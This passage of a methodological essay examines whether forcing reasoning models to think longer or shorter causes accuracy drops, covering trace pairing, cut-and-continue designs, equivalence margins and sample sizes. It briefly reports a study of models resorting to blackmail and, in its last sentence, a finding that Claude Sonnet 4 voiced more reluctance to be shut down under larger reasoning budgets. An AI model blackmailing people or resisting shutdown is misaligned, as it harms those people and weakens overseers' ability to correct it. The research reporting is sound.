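4. Therefore, forcing did not cause the decline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it must reject at least one of them.

### Do the premises hold?

In some models, accuracy falls as forced traces get longer. *The Markovian Thinker* describes a small model that kept its correct answer through two forced continuations, each starting with "Wait". In the next one, it reopened parts of the problem it had already settled and ended on a wrong answer. But accuracy levelled off instead of declining in three of the five models whose traces Zeng and colleagues extended forty times. In *Budget Internalization*, extensions left accuracy unchanged or slightly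 higher when the model had room to finish.

For the model that Zhou and colleagues tested, accuracy on AIME fell by 0.9 points, with a reported 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.4. That interval is too narrow to account for the choice of questions. If only one of sixty answers changed, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. Accuracy also fell on GPQA Diamond, by 2.5 points between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens. This gives premise 1 some support, though the drop amounts to about five of 198 questions. We should read premise 1 as a claim about a particular model, benchmark and range of lengths.

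Premise 2 is well supported in claiming that natural traces lose accuracy as they get longer, which often happens even among traces for the same question. Its claim that they lose as much accuracy as forced traces is much less certain. Zhou and colleagues' figures for the two kinds of trace differ by less than a point in every token range, but with 312 traces of each kind, the margin of error on a difference is about 8 points, and it is larger within each range because there are fewer traces. The 2025 studies that tested both kinds of length on the same tasks often found that accuracy moved in opposite directions.

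The argument's main weakness is premise 3, which assumes that accuracy could decline in natural traces only for a reason they share with forced ones. Accuracy could decline in natural traces because the long ones come from harder questions, and in forced traces because "Wait" leads the model to abandon correct answers. A decline in both therefore doesn't rule out an artefact of forcing. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results. It split 120 questions into halves by the typical length of their solutions, noted that the halves may differ in difficulty, and did not treat the difference between them as an effect of length.

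The best reply is that two unrelated causes would rarely produce the same numbers, but the strength of this reply depends on how precise the match is. In the earlier worked example, long natural traces were 51.1% accurate, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and forced traces would have been 65% accurate if forcing were harmless. Suppose that separate damage from forcing was equally likely to put forced accuracy anywhere between 30% and 65%. Forced accuracy would then fall within 10 points of the natural figure 57% of the time by coincidence, compared with about 95% of the time if both kinds of trace declined for the same reason. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds of a shared cause by only about 1.7. With a margin of 3 points, a coincidental match would happen 17% of the time, and agreement would multiply the odds by about 5.5.

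A precise match is therefore evidence of a shared cause, but that cause may not be length. Both figures may fall only because the longer ranges contain harder questions.

### What agreement and disagreement would mean

The table shows how each possible result of the comparison would look under five explanations.

| What is really happening | Natural and forced accuracy agree | Forced accuracy is lower | Natural accuracy is lower |
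|---|---|---|---|
| Length causes errors in both kinds of trace | Expected | Forcing adds errors of its own | Hard questions or wrong turns add errors to natural traces |
| Hard questions lower natural accuracy, and forcing lowers forced accuracy | Coincidence | Forcing does more damage than the mix of questions | The mix of questions does more damage than forcing |
| Wrong turns lower natural accuracy, and forcing lowers forced accuracy | Coincidence | Forcing does more damage than wrong turns | Wrong turns do more damage than forcing |
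| Both kinds of trace answer harder questions in the longer ranges | Expected, even if length and forcing do no harm | Forcing adds errors | Wrong turns add errors to natural traces |
| Forcing and length do no harm, and only natural traces decline | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

No single result settles the question, because each fits several explanations. In most of the disagreements among the 2025 studies, accuracy was lower with natural reasoning than with forced reasoning. This is consistent with forcing being harmless, but also with forcing doing some harm, if wrong turns in natural reasoning do more harm.

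Comparing traces from the same question rules out the explanations based on hard questions, but wrong turns could still explain the result. To rule out wrong turns too, researchers need to compare traces that share a beginning.

### Sampling and pairing traces

A stronger check starts with many natural traces for each question, perhaps 32. The researcher uses the same prompt and temperature for natural and forced traces, and sets the token limit far above the longest range of interest. The researcher also records each trace's actual token count, as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did in studying cognitive bias in language models. It also helps to log every attempt by the model to stop during extensions, as *Brief Is Better* did.

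In *Entertain, then Cancel*, a separate study from the count of "wait" described earlier, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) planned much of this design for a question about language. When somebody says "some students passed", most listeners infer that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. The researchers tested whether thinking changes which reading a model chooses. Their plan included runs with thinking switched off, caps from 64 to 2,048 tokens, natural stopping, extensions past the natural stop, and eight natural samples per item, grouped by length.

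Before the main runs, the researchers decided to count a change in how often a model chose a reading only if it went in the same direction under caps and across natural traces of different lengths. For tasks with a correct answer, they would attribute a drop in accuracy to truncation if it appeared only under a cap. Setting rules like these in advance prevents researchers from deciding after seeing the results whether to trust the capped runs or the natural traces.

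The next step is to pair traces of the same length on the same question. For example, the researcher might take natural traces of 10,000 and 5,000 tokens, then extend the shorter one to 10,000.

However, the shorter trace probably started with an advantage. In the tests by Hassid and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's shortest natural traces were 22 points more accurate than its longest. If extending the short traces lowered their accuracy by 10 points, they would still be 12 points more accurate than the long ones. The researcher should therefore record the short trace's answer before extending it, and report the change in accuracy after the extension as well as the gap from the long natural trace.

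Some questions will produce no pairs because all their natural traces are about the same length. The results then apply only to the remaining questions, so the report should include how many there are and how often the model solves them.

### Cutting a trace and letting the model continue

To test whether a natural trace loses a correct answer, the researcher cuts it at fixed points, such as every 2,000 tokens. At each cut, the researcher inserts the end-of-thinking marker and samples several answers. Separately, the researcher lets the model continue freely from the same cut, several times, until it stops by itself. E is the share of the immediate answers that are correct, and R is the share of the free continuations that end correctly.

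We can compare E with the original trace's final answer to see whether the trace lost an answer it had. This requires more than one immediate answer per cut, because a single answer can be right or wrong by chance.

The free continuations show how often answers change without forcing. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* tested this on five models by cutting each trace at 75% of its length, letting the model regenerate the rest, and checking whether it reached the same answer. The rates include only problems on which the model had given both right and wrong answers.

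| Model and benchmark | Same answer again, if the original was right | Same answer again, if the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, olympiad science questions | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| Nemotron2-9B, AIME 2025 | 69.5% | 43.2% |
| Nemotron2-9B, olympiad science questions | 45.0% | 37.5% |

On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B lost about a third of its right answers without anyone inserting "Wait". If an extension experiment found the same rate of loss, this baseline would be a reason not to attribute the loss to the extension. But the two rates are comparable only if the continuations start from the same point in the reasoning. A cut at 75% leaves a quarter of the reasoning to redo, whereas an extension starts after the model has finished.

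R − E estimates what the model gains by continuing naturally from a given point. If it is negative on average, the model would have done better to stop there, which is direct evidence of natural overthinking. The cap may make some of the immediate answers worse, so that E is too low. This would overstate the gain from continuing, so it can't produce a false sign of overthinking.

The researcher should check that forced answers behave sensibly where the correct result is known. Kou and colleagues did this with an empty trace, where Qwen3-8B chose the "not all" reading of "some" in 35.8% of cases, close to its 38.8% with thinking switched off. The share rose to 52.0% when they cut the model's natural traces after 128 tokens, and fell to 1.1% by the end of the traces. The traces were natural, so extension can't have caused the fall. Both readings are legitimate, so the fall isn't a loss of accuracy.

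The researcher must also choose which traces to cut without looking at their final answers. The original ending is then one more random continuation and should be correct about as often as the regenerated ones. If it isn't, the researcher probably generated the original and the new endings under different settings.

### Separating the forcing from the extra length

The same technique can separate the effect of forcing from the effect of continuing. The researcher cuts a trace just before its natural stop and lets the model regenerate the ending many times. Most attempts will stop again almost at once, but some may continue for thousands of tokens. Those are natural long traces with the same beginning as the forced trace.

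Let B be accuracy at the natural stop, X accuracy after forcing the trace to a certain length, and N accuracy among the regenerated traces that reach about the same length by themselves. Then

X − B = (X − N) + (N − B).

The left side is the total change after extension. X − N is the part that comes from forcing, and N − B is the part associated with continuing naturally.

Suppose accuracy is 70% at the natural stop and 58% after extension. If the regenerated traces are 68% accurate, forcing accounts for 10 of the 12 lost points. If they are 59% accurate, forcing accounts for only 1 point, and the experiment would support the idea that long reasoning itself lowers accuracy.

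If the model carries on in only one attempt out of fifty, each usable trace will take fifty attempts on average, although the failed ones are short and need little compute. A model may also carry on mainly when it has just noticed a problem, in which case N − B isn't purely an effect of length. Still, the traces share a question and almost all their reasoning up to the first stop, which removes most of the differences that made the original comparison hard to interpret.

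### Varying the inserted text

An extension adds both further reasoning and a particular word. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) give reasons not to assume that inserted text has the same effect as text the model produces itself. They studied a scenario in which models may resort to blackmail, and tried to discourage it by adding a sentence of doubt, a pause or an ethical question to the reasoning. They wrote some of these sentences themselves or took them from other models or other traces. They got the rest from the model itself, by resampling its next sentence until it expressed the intended idea.

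Sentences from elsewhere hardly changed the rate of blackmail, while the model's own sentences changed it much more and in some cases eliminated it. On mathematics problems, however, handwritten sentences left the next stretch of reasoning unaffected in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones. An inserted doubt may therefore disturb mathematical reasoning more than a doubt the model raises itself. This matters because most of the evidence about budget forcing comes from mathematics.

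The choice of word can matter too. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trained a special token to replace "Wait". The trained token improved accuracy by up to 4 points on benchmarks where ordinary forcing helped, but gave no significant advantage on the others.

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) rotated four phrases, "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait", to keep models out of loops. Choosing the phrase at random each time would be better for a check on artefacts. In a fixed rotation, "Alternatively" always comes after "Wait", so we can't separate the effect of the phrase from that of one more extension. One group of traces should get no added text. For these traces, the software would block the end-of-thinking marker and let the model generate its own next word.

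If accuracy falls only after "Wait", the word is the cause. If it falls after every phrase and also with no added text, the cause is either the extra length or preventing the model from stopping. The regenerated traces described above can help distinguish these two causes.

Capped and extended traces need separate results, because a single figure for all forced traces can average effects that differ in size or even direction. In *Budget Internalization*, capping traces at about 4,000 tokens and forcing an answer raised Qwen3.5-4B's AIME accuracy by 8.9 points, whereas the extensions mentioned above brought no gain there.

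Researchers can also change two things at once by accident. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared ordinary generation limited to 512 tokens with generation in which only the thinking was capped at 512. The capped runs allowed 2,012 tokens in total, so the model also had more room to answer. The paper acknowledges that its results support conclusions only about the combined change, not about the cap alone.

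### Deciding in advance what counts as a match

The researcher should define a flip before collecting results. For example, a negative flip might require at least six of eight immediate answers at a cut to be correct and the final answer to be wrong. A positive flip would then require at least six of the eight to be wrong and the final answer to be correct. The same definition should apply to natural, extended and regenerated traces. The researcher should also decide in advance how to score unfinished traces.

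The rule for extracting answers should also be held constant. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that changing this rule raised one model's measured accuracy on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model's output was identical.

The most important decision is how close natural and forced accuracy must be to count as equal. An ordinary significance test checks for evidence of a difference, and a small experiment may find none only because it is small. In an equivalence test, the researcher instead chooses a margin m and must show that the true difference is smaller than m in either direction. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to reject that natural traces are better by m or more, and the other to reject that forced traces are. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −m and +m.

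The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores, and reports results for margins of 5 and 7. For reasoning traces, the obvious guide is the size of the decline in accuracy. If forced accuracy falls by 6 points, forcing could cause up to half of that decline and still stay within a 3-point margin.

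The check should also allow for an inconclusive result. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* set 5 points as the smallest difference that mattered. One of its differences was 6.0 points, but the interval ran from 3.8 to 8.5, which includes 5, so the result was classed as "inconclusive". Gema and colleagues used a looser rule. They called a trend flat if accuracy changed by less than 2 points, without requiring a narrow interval, so a flat trend doesn't establish equivalence.

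Equivalence is hard to show. Kou and colleagues tested whether thinking left a model's reading of contrasts such as "good" and "excellent" unchanged to within 3 points, and only 2 of 42 models passed.

### How many traces the check needs

For two independent groups of n traces, each with accuracy p, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy, a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points therefore needs

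n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 2,130

traces in each group. With 312 in each, the interval is about plus or minus 8 points.

Even 2,130 traces would usually be too few to pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. The 90% interval would extend 2.5 points either side of the measured difference, so that difference would have to be within 0.5 points of zero. This would happen only about a quarter of the time, even if natural and forced traces were truly equal. For an 80% chance of passing,

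n = 2p(1 − p) × ((1.645 + 1.282)/m)²,

which comes to about 4,760 traces in each group.

Singh's formula gives smaller numbers because it uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. That value gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success, but equivalence requires both to succeed. If the true difference is zero, the chance of that is 60%, so Singh's sample sizes are about 28% too small for the stated 80% power.

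The required number of traces grows quickly as the margin shrinks. A check that could rule out forcing as the cause of the whole 0.9-point decline on AIME would need a margin of at most 0.9 points, which would require about 53,000 independent traces of each kind.

Pairing can reduce these numbers. The formula then uses d, the share of pairs in which exactly one trace is correct, in place of 2p(1 − p). A 3-point margin needs about 1,900 pairs if d is 20%, but pairing gives no reduction if d is 50%.

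Two scores can also be close when many individual answers differ. In one of Singh's examples, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 arithmetic problems, but one version alone solved 9.1% of the problems and the other alone solved 8.5%. Singh recommends publishing these counts with the score difference, the margin and the result for every question.

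All these sample sizes assume independent traces, but repeated answers to the same question are not independent. *Budget Internalization* collected sixteen answers to each of sixty AIME problems. For one trained model with 56.5% accuracy, the 95% interval was plus or minus 10 points. If all 960 answers had been independent, it would have been about plus or minus 3 points.

Comparing traces within each question removes differences in difficulty, but forcing may still do more harm on some questions than on others. With Q questions and k traces of each kind per question, the standard error of the average difference is roughly

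√((τ² + 2v/k)/Q),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between questions and v is the average variance of a single answer to a question. Suppose τ is 10 points and v is 0.15. For an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point margin, the standard error must be about 1.03 points or less. With the sixty AIME problems, it can't fall below 1.29, however many traces the researcher samples. With 500 questions, eight traces of each kind per question would be enough.

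### Which claims need natural traces

A developer who plans to cap a model's reasoning needs to know the model's accuracy at that cap, measured by asking for an answer the same way the finished product will. They can do this without knowing how natural long traces behave.

Wang and colleagues report figures of this kind, averaged over seven models and five benchmarks. The models scored 76.9% when they ran to the end. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, they scored 71.7% at 38% of the cost, and with a cap of 8,000, they scored 76.2% at 74% of the cost. These scores include the natural answers of models that finished in time. That mixture is a problem for studying how caps affect reasoning, but it is what the developer's users would receive. The developer can choose between these caps without knowing why the tighter one lowers accuracy.

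Similarly, someone who plans to add "Wait" needs only results from extended traces, provided those traces use the same words and number of extensions. Evaluating a rule for stopping early also requires the model's accuracy when it finishes by itself. Zhou and colleagues report that their stopping rule keeps 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the computation. But the peak comes from the best forced budget, whereas most users would otherwise let the model run until it stopped.

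Natural traces are essential for claims about what models do when nobody controls how long they reason. These include the claims that reasoning models abandon correct answers as they keep reasoning, and that people who don't limit this reasoning are paying for worse results. Natural traces are also essential for the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more reluctance to be shut down when larger reasoning budgets were requested.
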